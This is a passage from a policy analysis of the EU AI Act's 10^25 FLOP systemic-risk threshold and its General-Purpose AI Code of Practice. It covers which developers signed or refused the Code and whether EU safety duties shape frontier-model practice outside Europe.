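This formula works for a faulty toaster, because an inspector can estimate how often it will catch fire and how much damage a fire would do. It works poorly for a system that slightly disadvantages one group in each of 100,000 decisions, because each decision does little harm and the injustice lies in the total. Harms to other rights cannot be measured at all. A developer can follow every technical standard and still miss these harms.

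If companies then apply EU standards worldwide, customers and officials may assume that a compliant system respects people's rights, and designers may neglect whatever the standards omit. Governments could spread the same weakness by copying the law. Almada and Radu consider this less likely because most states do not share the EU's constitutional limits and can protect rights directly, though a state that lacks technical expertise might still copy the EU's text.

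They also worry about the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that was then negotiating a treaty on AI. The treaty could have filled the gap, since its draft began from general principles such as equality and human dignity. But the EU instructed its negotiators to make the treaty compatible with the Act. Although this was ordinary diplomacy rather than a market effect, it could spread the same defect more widely.

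Almada and Radu agree with those who expect the Act to have a limited effect outside the EU, but they think its rules for systemic-risk models are more likely to spread than most of its other rules. The rules for these models are strict by international standards. A company also has little control over whether its model falls in this class, because the Commission or the compute threshold decides, whereas makers of many other systems can declare that their own product is not high-risk. And because smaller businesses build on a few companies' models, separate European versions are hard to maintain. Their article therefore gives reasons to expect that the duties attached to the 10^25 line will spread, but also reasons to doubt what that would achieve.

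The side-effect may also be milder for these duties than for the rest of the Act. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, developers estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, which is again the product-safety approach. That approach suits biological weapons and cyberattacks much better than discrimination. If the chapter became a worldwide norm, it would mostly spread protection against catastrophes and little of the EU's agenda on rights.

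A year later, in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) was more sceptical about the spread itself and distinguished friction from active resistance. One source of friction is that many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the rules on general-purpose models, even if they wanted to. Resistance comes from companies that find it easier to lobby against the rules or split their products, and from governments that want their own policy or prefer to follow another ally.

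He added that laws can become similar without any of this. The Act's definition of an AI system draws on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Other lawmakers use the same source, so two laws can share a definition without either copying the other.

### Crum's alternative to the Brussels effect

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam contrasts the Brussels effect with a rival theory based on this kind of mutual influence, "experimentalist governance", which he takes from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It applies when several governments face the same problem and none of them knows which rules will work. Each government tries its own approach, involves the people it regulates because they know things it does not, watches what happens elsewhere, and revises its rules based on experience. Governments may end up with similar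 rules because those rules worked, without any one government setting the standard, or may keep different rules where their circumstances differ.

Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum, with the Brussels effect at the extreme where everyone recognises the EU as the rule-setter. He places the Act nearer the experimentalist end because so much of it is procedure. It mostly requires companies to assess, document and justify what they do, and leaves the standards for later. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models partway through the legislative process, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, with centralised supervision instead of the national supervision used for high-risk systems. Crum thinks the EU has in effect set up two approaches side by side and may learn which works better.

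The way the Code was drafted supports Crum's case. Companies took part, along with academics, civil society and public bodies. Crum expects participants in such a process to draw on what they have learned in markets outside the EU. If American developers helped write the rules they now follow, the EU did not simply impose its standard on them. He also notes that AI companies have their own reason to want regulation, since official oversight can make customers trust their products.

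His argument about markets is less persuasive for frontier models. He expects the AI industry to fragment because customers can replace one model with another fairly easily, and he concludes that companies can tailor applications to each country. But few companies can train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and a car maker that adapts such a model for its European cars does not change the model itself. He was also writing in August 2025, a year before enforcement began.

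The two theories differ most clearly in the direction of influence. If another government classified models by measured capability instead of compute, found that this worked, and the European Commission then amended its threshold to match, that would be experimentalist governance. If other governments kept adopting the EU's figure and the EU learned nothing from them, Bradford's theory would fit better. Article 51, which requires the Commission to update the threshold, is compatible with both.

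Such learning could already happen in the international network of AI safety institutes that Christoph describes, which coordinates methods for evaluating models and whose members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner's forecast of "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually turn into shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. A developer could adopt the same tests by this route even if the Act did not exist.

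### Did the Code record what developers already did?

The best support for this view is that developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks before the Code required them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish such frameworks and to set limits on the risks they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published one after the summit. The final Code came out in July 2025.

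On this reading, the drafters wrote down a practice that developers had invented. As Stelling and colleagues observe, new legislation increasingly builds on the developers' frameworks, so influence has run from the developers to the lawmakers.

Although the 2023 frameworks came before the Code, they came after the EU had begun to legislate on AI. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments vote on laws, gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, in the same week as the Seoul summit. Companies may have acted partly because they saw regulation coming, in Europe or elsewhere, but the dates alone cannot show whether they did.

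The early frameworks also committed companies to rather little. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve against 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. The Code adds more specific duties, such as giving the AI Office an unredacted framework and reporting incidents by set deadlines. This suggests that developers supplied the basic idea and the Code made parts of it more exact. Only those additions can count as new conduct caused by the EU.

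Another reply is that a practice changes when it becomes enforceable, even if nobody behaves differently on the day the law takes effect. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise on its own when keeping it becomes burdensome. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

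A developer that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe cannot drop its duties under the Act, even if it leaves the Code. The law could therefore matter most when competition gives developers a reason to do less.

One problem with the reply is that the Code lets each signatory decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company might weaken a promise like Anthropic's by rewriting its own criteria and defending the change. Anthropic also acted more than five months before the Commission could impose fines, so its case cannot show whether an enforceable duty would have stopped it.

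Suppose that in 2027 a developer wants to save money by ending its tests for biological-weapons risk, and the Act prevents this. If the developer offers the same model in every market, EU law also preserves the benefit of the tests for customers in Texas. That would be a de facto Brussels effect, even though the company invented the tests itself. If the developer would have kept testing anyway, the Act made no difference in Texas. A developer's behavior when it has a reason to stop testing is therefore better evidence of a Brussels effect than the date it started.

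### Five questions on which the views part

1. Which developers sign the Code, and how much of it? On Bradford's theory, even reluctant companies will find some way to comply. Those who expect a limited effect would predict that companies accept as few commitments as they can. If the Code mainly records existing practice, the companies whose own policies already resemble it should sign most readily.

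2. Do developers carry out the duties outside the EU, and would they do so without the Act? If compliance is easy to split, they should run the same tests for everyone but write full reports only for the AI Office. If they were converging anyway, the conduct should be older than the duty, and should continue where no European rule applies.

3. Have other countries or US states adopted 10^25 itself? A foreign statute with the same figure would point to copying. A different figure, or a trigger based on capabilities, would fit better with governments that learn from one another and then choose for themselves.

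4. Do the duties reach Chinese developers and open-weight models? The EU's market gives it leverage only over companies with something to lose in Europe. An open-weight model is the same file in every country, which favours a single standard, but its developer cannot control the copies after release.

5. Will the AI Office enforce the duties in the face of opposition from the US government? If it does not, a legal duty may prove little firmer than a voluntary promise, and the best reply to the argument from timing fails.

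## Who signed the Code, who signed part of it and who refused

The European Commission publishes a list of the Code's signatories. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, xAI has signed one chapter, and Meta has refused. No Chinese developer is on the list. The list shows which companies accepted the Commission's preferred way of proving compliance in Europe. It is weaker evidence that the 10^25 FLOP line is becoming a worldwide standard, partly because most signatories have probably never trained a model with that much compute.

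### How the list has changed

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha among them. Copies of the European Commission's page from four dates show the number of signatories then rose slightly and fell. The table leaves out xAI, which the page mentions separately in all four copies.

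| Date of the copy | Signatories | Changes since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and re-inventa appear; Re-AuditIA disappears |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta appears; eight names disappear |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight names on the European Commission's list in April but not in August are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None is a known developer of frontier models. They disappeared from the list in the three and a half months before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

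The European Commission gives no reason for the change, so the following explanations are guesses. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and some of the eight may have decided that the Code was not worth the trouble once enforcement was near. Only providers and potential future providers of general-purpose models can sign, so the Commission may instead have removed companies that turned out to be neither.

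### Signatories above and below the line

The list does not show which signatories have a systemic-risk model, so this is an estimate. The Austrian regulator's figure puts Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, at nearly four times the line. The flagship models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have released since then are almost certainly over it too. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI also train their own large models and probably have at least one over the line, though this is less certain.

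That leaves fifteen of the 21 signatories. Some may have a model near the line, but many are small or specialised. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Fastweb is an Italian telecoms company, and ServiceNow sells software for managing work inside large organisations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) said the Safety and Security chapter applies to only a "handful" of companies.

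If one of the smaller signatories trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the training compute under the Commission's formula is 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is over 10^23, the Commission's rough indicator of a general-purpose model, so the company probably has duties on documentation, copyright and training data. But the model would need about 24 times as much compute to reach the systemic-risk line of 10^25 FLOP. The company's signature therefore concerns the Transparency and Copyright chapters, which don't depend on that line.

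According to the European Commission, a company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, and should then specify which of its models it will cover. A company that did this would be voluntarily applying the chapter's duties below the 10^25 FLOP line. The list of signatories does not show whether any company has done so.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. In *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, who wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that it would slow the development and release of frontier models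 in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

Kaplan presented this as a European complaint as well as an American one. In the LinkedIn post, which TipRanks quotes, he cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The Commission did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amending law of 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The general-purpose duties had already applied for almost a year when that law passed.

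Kaplan did not say which measures he thought went too far, so his second objection is hard to assess. If he is right, Meta could satisfy the Act with less than the Code requires, and refusing would be sensible, though Meta would still have to persuade the AI Office that its own measures were enough. His point about legal uncertainty has some basis, because even a signatory gets no legal presumption that it complies. But a company that refuses has even less certainty, because it has no agreed method of showing that it complies.

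Meta was still not on the European Commission's list of the Code's signatories in September 2026. Its refusal matters more now that it develops a new family of models, called Muse. Llama models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, but a Muse model over the 10^25 FLOP line would have to comply as soon as Meta placed it on that market.

In July 2026 Meta did sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026) confirmed this on the company's behalf in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, and the European Commission (2026) lists Meta among the signatories of the part for providers of generative AI systems. That code covers watermarks, metadata and visible labels under Article 50 of the Act. Its duties do not depend on how much compute went into a model. About 190 organisations had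 signed it by the end of July.

PPC Land (2026) points out that a company can accept the labelling code and reject the general-purpose one without contradiction. Meta had been labelling AI-generated content on its platforms since 2024, so signing committed it to extending an existing practice. Reinisch still warned against a growing number of labels that would confuse people and add "regulatory complexity" for companies. The signature shows that Meta does not refuse every voluntary code from Brussels, but it does not change Meta's 2025 refusal of the general-purpose code.

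### xAI's partial signature

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its reasons. The company said that it supported AI safety and that part of the Act and the Code promoted it. The other parts contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

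xAI thus accepted the one chapter that is tied to the 10^25 line and rejected the two that apply to every provider. For the systemic-risk duties, it has chosen the same method of compliance as OpenAI or Anthropic. For transparency and copyright it is in Meta's position.

Some companies that signed everything had similar complaints. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Agence Europe quotes his concerns about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Microsoft also signed, though its head of European government affairs said that the Act "would benefit from simplification", TechInformed reported. Google and Meta criticised the Code in much the same terms but only Google signed, so a signature is poor evidence that a company approves of the rules.

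The signatures and refusals partly fit each of the rival views. Bradford's theory predicts Google's reluctant signature, and also Meta's refusal, provided that Meta complies with the Act in some other way. xAI signed only one of the three chapters and seems to have accepted as little as it could, as those who expect a limited effect would predict. Its choice also fits the view that the Code mostly records existing practice, because the chapter it signed, Safety and Security, resembles the frontier safety frameworks that developers were already publishing. On that view, xAI refused the other two chapters because they went beyond existing practice.

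### What a signature buys and what refusal costs

The main benefit of signing is a known route to compliance, so a developer doesn't have to devise and defend its own method. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

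The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta had revenue of $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $225 billion and its maximum fine about $6.8 billion. Signatories face the same maximum, but if adherence to the Code reduced such a fine by a tenth, a company of Meta's size would save nearly $700 million.

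The AI Office said in 2025 that early signatories might need time to put every measure in place, for example on cybersecurity, and that it would treat them as acting in good faith in the meantime. So even a company over the 10^25 FLOP line that signed in August 2025 may not yet have been following the whole Code.

The newest benefit of signing is a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the Code. Membership is optional, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) names OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members and reports that the group first met at the end of January 2026. The Code had 29 signatories, including xAI, when *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules,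 covered the launch in early February.

The Taskforce had met four times by mid-July. The CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the fourth meeting covered the Code's safety and copyright chapters. The AI Office discussed how information about a model's behaviour in real use could add to the tests that developers run before release. The meeting also addressed how developers' web crawlers deal with websites that reserve their rights.

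These details affect how demanding the Code is in practice. A signatory that already monitors its model after release can argue that its method should count as adequate, and other signatories may then adopt it. This is close to what Crum means by experimentalist governance, in which regulators learn from the companies they regulate.

A company that does not sign the Code loses this influence. If Meta submits the gap analysis the Commission suggests, the AI Office may judge it partly against a standard that Meta's competitors help interpret.

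Refusing to sign also has more immediate consequences, because a non-signatory must report its measures to the AI Office and can expect extra requests for information, which may cover later changes to its models. The AI Office's stated reason for the extra requests is that it knows less about how non-signatories comply. It sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

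Signing the Code is a limited commitment. A company can leave whenever it likes, and its signature covers only the current text. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, signatories will have to decide whether to sign the new version. These terms make it unsurprising that most of the large American developers signed. Meta's refusal needs more explanation, and Kaplan's short statement provides only part of it.

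### From signatures to a worldwide standard

Signing the Code does not determine whether the systemic-risk duties apply, so more signatures do not mean that the 10^25 line is closer to being a common standard. The first three companies in the table are each assumed to have a model over the line on the EU market. The table also includes the small signatory from the example above.

| Developer | Has it signed the Safety and Security chapter? | Do the Act's systemic-risk duties apply? |
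|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, and no other chapter | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| Small signatory with a model of 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Optional | No |

If Meta signed tomorrow, the count would rise by one and its duties under the Act would stay the same. When eight small companies dropped off the list in 2026, the count fell by a quarter net of the one new name, but probably no developer over the line was among them. **The number of signatures measures how many companies accept one method of showing compliance, and says little about how many carry out the systemic-risk duties.**

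A company's decision to sign or refuse the Code is even weaker evidence of its view of the 10^25 figure. The Act had already set that figure, so neither OpenAI's signature nor Meta's refusal was a decision about it.

The signatures do show some convergence, though of a more modest kind. Several competing companies have agreed to consider the same four risks, send the AI Office the same kinds of report and meet the same deadlines. Their earlier frameworks had no common form. If the AI Office enforces these commitments, regulators and researchers will find it easier to compare developers' precautions. But each signatory still decides how much risk it will accept, and a company can agree to the safety procedures while rejecting the rest, as xAI did.

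A signature can also depend on who is asking and how much the document requires. On 29 September 2026, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the EU's Code, attended the lunch there but did not sign the accord, Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reported. The one-page accord calls for internal controls, independent auditors and board committees, but sets no deadline or penalties. The two lists of signatories don't show whether Meta or Microsoft cares more about safety.

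Chinese companies may be absent only because few of them do enough business in Europe to make signing worthwhile. Any that place a model over the 10^25 FLOP line on the EU market have the same duties as Meta.

Signatories may still apply the Code's measures to customers everywhere. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI described how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the Code. OpenAI may have changed its practices to match the Code, or the Code may already have matched them. Its signature doesn't show which, and would be equally valid if OpenAI applied some of the measures only in Europe.

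## Whether developers apply the EU duties outside the EU

Developers can easily confine some of the duties above the 10^25 line to Europe, such as reporting to the AI Office, but others, such as testing a model before release, are hard to limit that way. Large developers were already doing most of the things in this second group before the EU required them, which limits how much of the benefit outside Europe can be attributed to the Act.

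### Which duties stop at the border

Risk evaluation and security apply to the model itself. If a developer finds before launch that its model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and retrains it to refuse, every customer gets the retrained model. Protecting the weights, the model's trained parameters, also helps customers everywhere, as explained earlier. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the Code with developers' own policies. It reproduces the Code's Commitment 6, which asks signatories to protect the model and its physical infrastructure over the whole lifecycle. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, restricts and logs access to them, and guards the buildings that house them.

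Developers owe other duties only to EU authorities. They notify the Commission and send the AI Office their full framework, their Model Reports and their reports of serious incidents. OpenAI has divided its legal responsibilities by jurisdiction. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, and that company's directors oversee the risks "for EU purposes", while an American company is responsible for compliance with California's law. Because its EU provider is Irish, OpenAI should also not need to appoint an EU representative, which Article 54 requires only of providers from outside the EU.

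Whistleblower protections probably don't apply outside the EU either. Prović (2025) points out in *From Code to Compliance* that the final Code merely refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which is unlikely to cover employees in the United States.

A developer can vary the rest by region, including the release date, features, filters and how closely it monitors use. The safety measures that artificialintelligenceact.eu lists from the Code include refusal training, filtering and monitoring. Refusal training changes the model, but filtering and monitoring operate around it, so a company could limit them to requests from the EU. The same commitment can therefore help people everywhere or only those in the EU, depending on which measure the developer picks.

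Some documents that developers prepare under EU rules also have effects outside the EU. OpenAI commits to updating the Model Report of a model covered by the Act if it has reason to think that the risks are no longer acceptable, and to considering an update for its most capable models every six months. The report is for the AI Office, but OpenAI has to reassess the model before updating the report, and any problem it finds concerns customers everywhere. According to an OpenAI help page, the company also publishes the summaries of training content that Article 53 requires, so people outside the EU can read them, but it directs EU customers to a request form for the model documentation.

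### What OpenAI and Anthropic have put in writing

In July 2026, OpenAI described how its work aligns with the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*. It wrote that it had strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the EU framework, but most of the safety practices it listed are older than the Code. OpenAI had long tested models before release and published system cards, which are public reports on those tests, and its Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. It did not claim to apply the EU's duties worldwide.

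The Frontier Governance Framework is more informative, because OpenAI wrote it to meet specific laws. It is both the framework California requires and the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code. It describes one risk assessment process for all in-scope models that OpenAI releases and sets no regional limit.

OpenAI also explains that the scope of this framework depends on legal compute thresholds, while that of the Preparedness Framework does not. California's threshold is 10^26, ten times the EU's. A model between the two thresholds falls under the framework only because of EU law, and customers outside Europe then benefit from the assessment too. **This is the clearest sign in either company's documents that the 10^25 line affects conduct outside Europe.** The spread is still weak, because OpenAI refers to the EU's legal category and has not adopted the figure as its own standard.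 If the Commission raised the threshold, the framework's scope would shrink. A model that OpenAI never offered in Europe would probably fall outside it.

Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance separate from its own policy. In December 2025, just before California's law took effect, it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as serving that law "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement does not mention the EU, although the Act's duties had applied for more than four months by then. California's law is more likely to have caused the publication, because it requires developers to publish such a framework, while the Code requires only a summary, and only when publishing it helps reduce risk.

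In its February post on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, Anthropic (2026) counted the EU's Code among the requirements it meets through public documents, including the compliance framework.

| Document | Which law does it serve? | What brings a model into scope? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The Act, through the Code, and California's law | Legal definitions, including compute thresholds |
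| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None (voluntary) | Capability |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | California's law and other requirements | "Frontier models", which Anthropic then assesses by capability |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None (voluntary) | Capability |

Neither company describes its risk assessments as limited to one region.

### Google, Microsoft and xAI

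The other large signatories also base their safety frameworks on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 tracks dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. xAI's sets limits on benchmark scores. All three concern the model, not customers in a particular region, so their tests should benefit users everywhere. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve companies' policies. METR noted that every policy in its first comparison, in August 2024, used capability thresholds.

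The Code may have affected the content or timing of the safety frameworks that xAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates xAI's framework to 20 August, three weeks after xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's to 22 September. But the Code can't explain why the companies had frameworks at all, because both had promised them at Seoul in 2024 and Google DeepMind was revising one it already had.

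A company that uses a capability trigger to decide which models to test would test the same ones even if the EU doubled its 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### How much of this did the EU cause?

Most of the tests and safeguards that apply to users worldwide predate the Code. Anthropic switched on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, two months before the final Code. They include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In its February post, the company credited its own policy for these safeguards, and in a post on the Code it wrote that the EU's mandatory frameworks build on that policy. The dates support Anthropic's account, though a company has an interest in claiming that regulators followed its lead.

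Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office writing in a personal capacity, reached a similar conclusion. In her view, the Code was designed less to spread new rules through the Brussels effect than to give legal weight to norms that were already emerging. The drafters of the Safety and Security chapter were more ambitious. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they called it a possible "starting point for global standards".

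American law is another possible cause. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills with international approaches up to June 2026 and found that four measures for frontier developers recur in both. It also found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. A developer that tests its models worldwide in 2026 may be following its own policy, the Act or a law in its home state, and the test looks the same in each case.

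Harmful manipulation helps to separate these causes because it is one of the four risks that the Code's signatories must consider, and California's law leaves it out. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in its first Preparedness Framework and dropped the category in April 2025, but harmful manipulation is now one of the four systemic risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement did not include it among the risks its compliance framework covers, but the July 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub did.

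OpenAI's case is the most informative of these, because the company had stopped tracking manipulation when it was free to choose. The Code is the most likely reason it put the risk back on its list. But OpenAI has done less about manipulation than about the other three risks. It defines three tiers of severity for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It also prefers to deal with manipulation by monitoring use after release, which a company can do region by region. So far, the EU's most distinctive addition has not led OpenAI to a well-developed test of the model for this risk.

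### What outsiders have verified

Nearly all the evidence so far is what companies have written about themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks and calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Many of the commitments are also too vague for outsiders to check in any country.

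External testing is easier to confirm because another organisation takes part. Anthropic names METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among its evaluators, and OpenAI also works with the two government bodies. Both companies had agreed to work with them by 2024, before the EU's duties applied. This is fairly good evidence that some testing would continue without the Act.

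There is also outside evidence on a duty owed only to the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented the omission as a breach of EU rules but noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Under its written framework, OpenAI checks each incident against the applicable reporting rules. The case is a reason for some caution in treating any of these frameworks as a record of what a company does, in Europe or elsewhere.

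### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Companies can separate Europe from other markets, and several have withheld AI products there while launching them elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries in May 2023, but to none in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked how Google would protect users' data. Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, in June 2024, when the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. A version with fewer features followed in March 2025. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

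Meta went further than delaying releases. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licence terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. Llama 4 had the same exclusion in April 2025. Axios reported that Meta was concerned about data protection law, which governs training on Europeans' data, rather than the AI Act.

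The size of the models supports that account. Meta built the largest multimodal version of Llama 3.2 on a language model with 70 billion parameters, which it had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, that training took 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The later training on images probably did not raise the total above 10^25 FLOP, so the systemic-risk duties would not have applied even if they had been in force.

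In all these cases, the company or a regulator cited privacy or competition law as the reason. The decisions all came before the general-purpose duties began in August 2025, so they can't show how developers respond to those duties once they apply. Prović mentioned that providers have threatened to delay European releases over AI rules, but named no case in which one had done so. The public reasons may also be partly bargaining positions, and Meta's phrase about an unpredictable environment was broad enough to cover the AI Act too.

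The cases show that Bradford's non-divisibility is weaker for services than for models. Apple withheld a feature from one of its largest markets for months while selling it elsewhere. Regional differences in access can also favour Europe. Since May 2026, OpenAI has run an EU Cyber Action Plan, through which it works with European cyber agencies and critical infrastructure operators to give them its most advanced cyber models.

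### When a developer excludes the EU

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that wants to avoid the Act must clearly exclude the EU market rather than simply not launch there. If a customer then takes the model into the EU anyway, the customer becomes the provider.

This transfers a heavy burden to the developer's customers. Suppose a software company in Ohio builds a legal assistant on a model over the 10^25 line that its developer has excluded from the EU, and sells the assistant to law firms in Lyon. The software company then owes the systemic-risk duties for a model it did not train. It would have to evaluate the model in depth and protect weights stored on someone else's servers. Few customers could do this, so in practice a clear exclusion probably keeps the model out of the EU.

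The Llama terms withheld rights from companies based in the EU, but made an exception for end users of products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build Llama 3.2 into an app and offer the app to Europeans. A developer that allows this has not clearly excluded the EU market, and might remain the provider.

### Three ways to release a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a Californian developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU line. This is below California's threshold of 10^26, so the state's duties for frontier models do not apply. The full round of tests will take a month. The developer can launch everywhere after the tests, launch outside the EU at once and in the EU a month later, or exclude the EU.

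| Duty under the Act | One global release | EU release a month later | No EU release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full risk evaluation | Before anyone can use the model | Before Europeans can use it | None |
| Protection of the weights | Yes, for every copy | Yes, by the EU launch at the latest | None |
| Notification and reports to the EU | Yes | Yes, though the Model Report can wait for the EU launch | None |
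| Filters and monitoring of use | Needed in the EU, optional elsewhere | Needed in the EU, optional elsewhere | None |
| Benefit to people elsewhere | Tests and security from the first day | Security by the EU launch, and any fixes a month late | None from the Act |

The duties stop applying in the last column only if the exclusion is clear. The developer may still test the model under its own policy, which would protect people in Texas just as well, but the Act would not be the reason.

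A developer that delays its European launch has to exclude the EU in its terms until then, or an American customer could bring the model into that market early. It also has to notify the Commission on the normal timetable, because it intends to sell in Europe and knows that the model is over the 10^25 FLOP line. The delay gives it a month in which customers elsewhere use the model before the full evaluation is complete. American customers would then in effect be testing the model for Europeans, which is close to the reverse of a Brussels effect.

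Some invented numbers show why a company might do this. If the model earns $100 million a month, and 15% of that comes from the EU, then:

- holding back the global launch for a month of tests costs $100 million;
- holding back only the European launch costs $15 million;
- leaving the EU costs $15 million every month, or $180 million a year.

Leaving the EU market is the worst choice over any long period unless compliance is very expensive, as Bradford's theory predicts. But a developer that would not otherwise test before release saves $85 million by delaying only its EU release. If a developer's own policy already requires the tests before any launch, it saves nothing by releasing later in the EU than elsewhere. It will probably choose a single global release, and the Act will have changed little for its customers outside the EU.

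The Act would make the most difference to a developer between these two, one that would otherwise skip the tests but finds it too awkward to launch in the EU separately. A staggered release annoys multinational customers and looks bad if something goes wrong in the first month. Such a developer would test the model before releasing it anywhere because the Act requires the tests for the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published testing policies before the EU duties began, so a newer or less cautious company is a more likely example.

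## Whether other countries and US states adopted the number

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have all written a threshold of 10^26 FLOP into law, ten times the EU's. But many of the duties they attached to it resemble the Code's, so the number and the duties need separate histories.

### The thresholds side by side

| Law | Training compute | Revenue condition | Main duty | Dates |
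|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's Act | More than 10^25 | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Duties since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | None | Report training and safety tests to the federal government | October 2023 to January 2025 |
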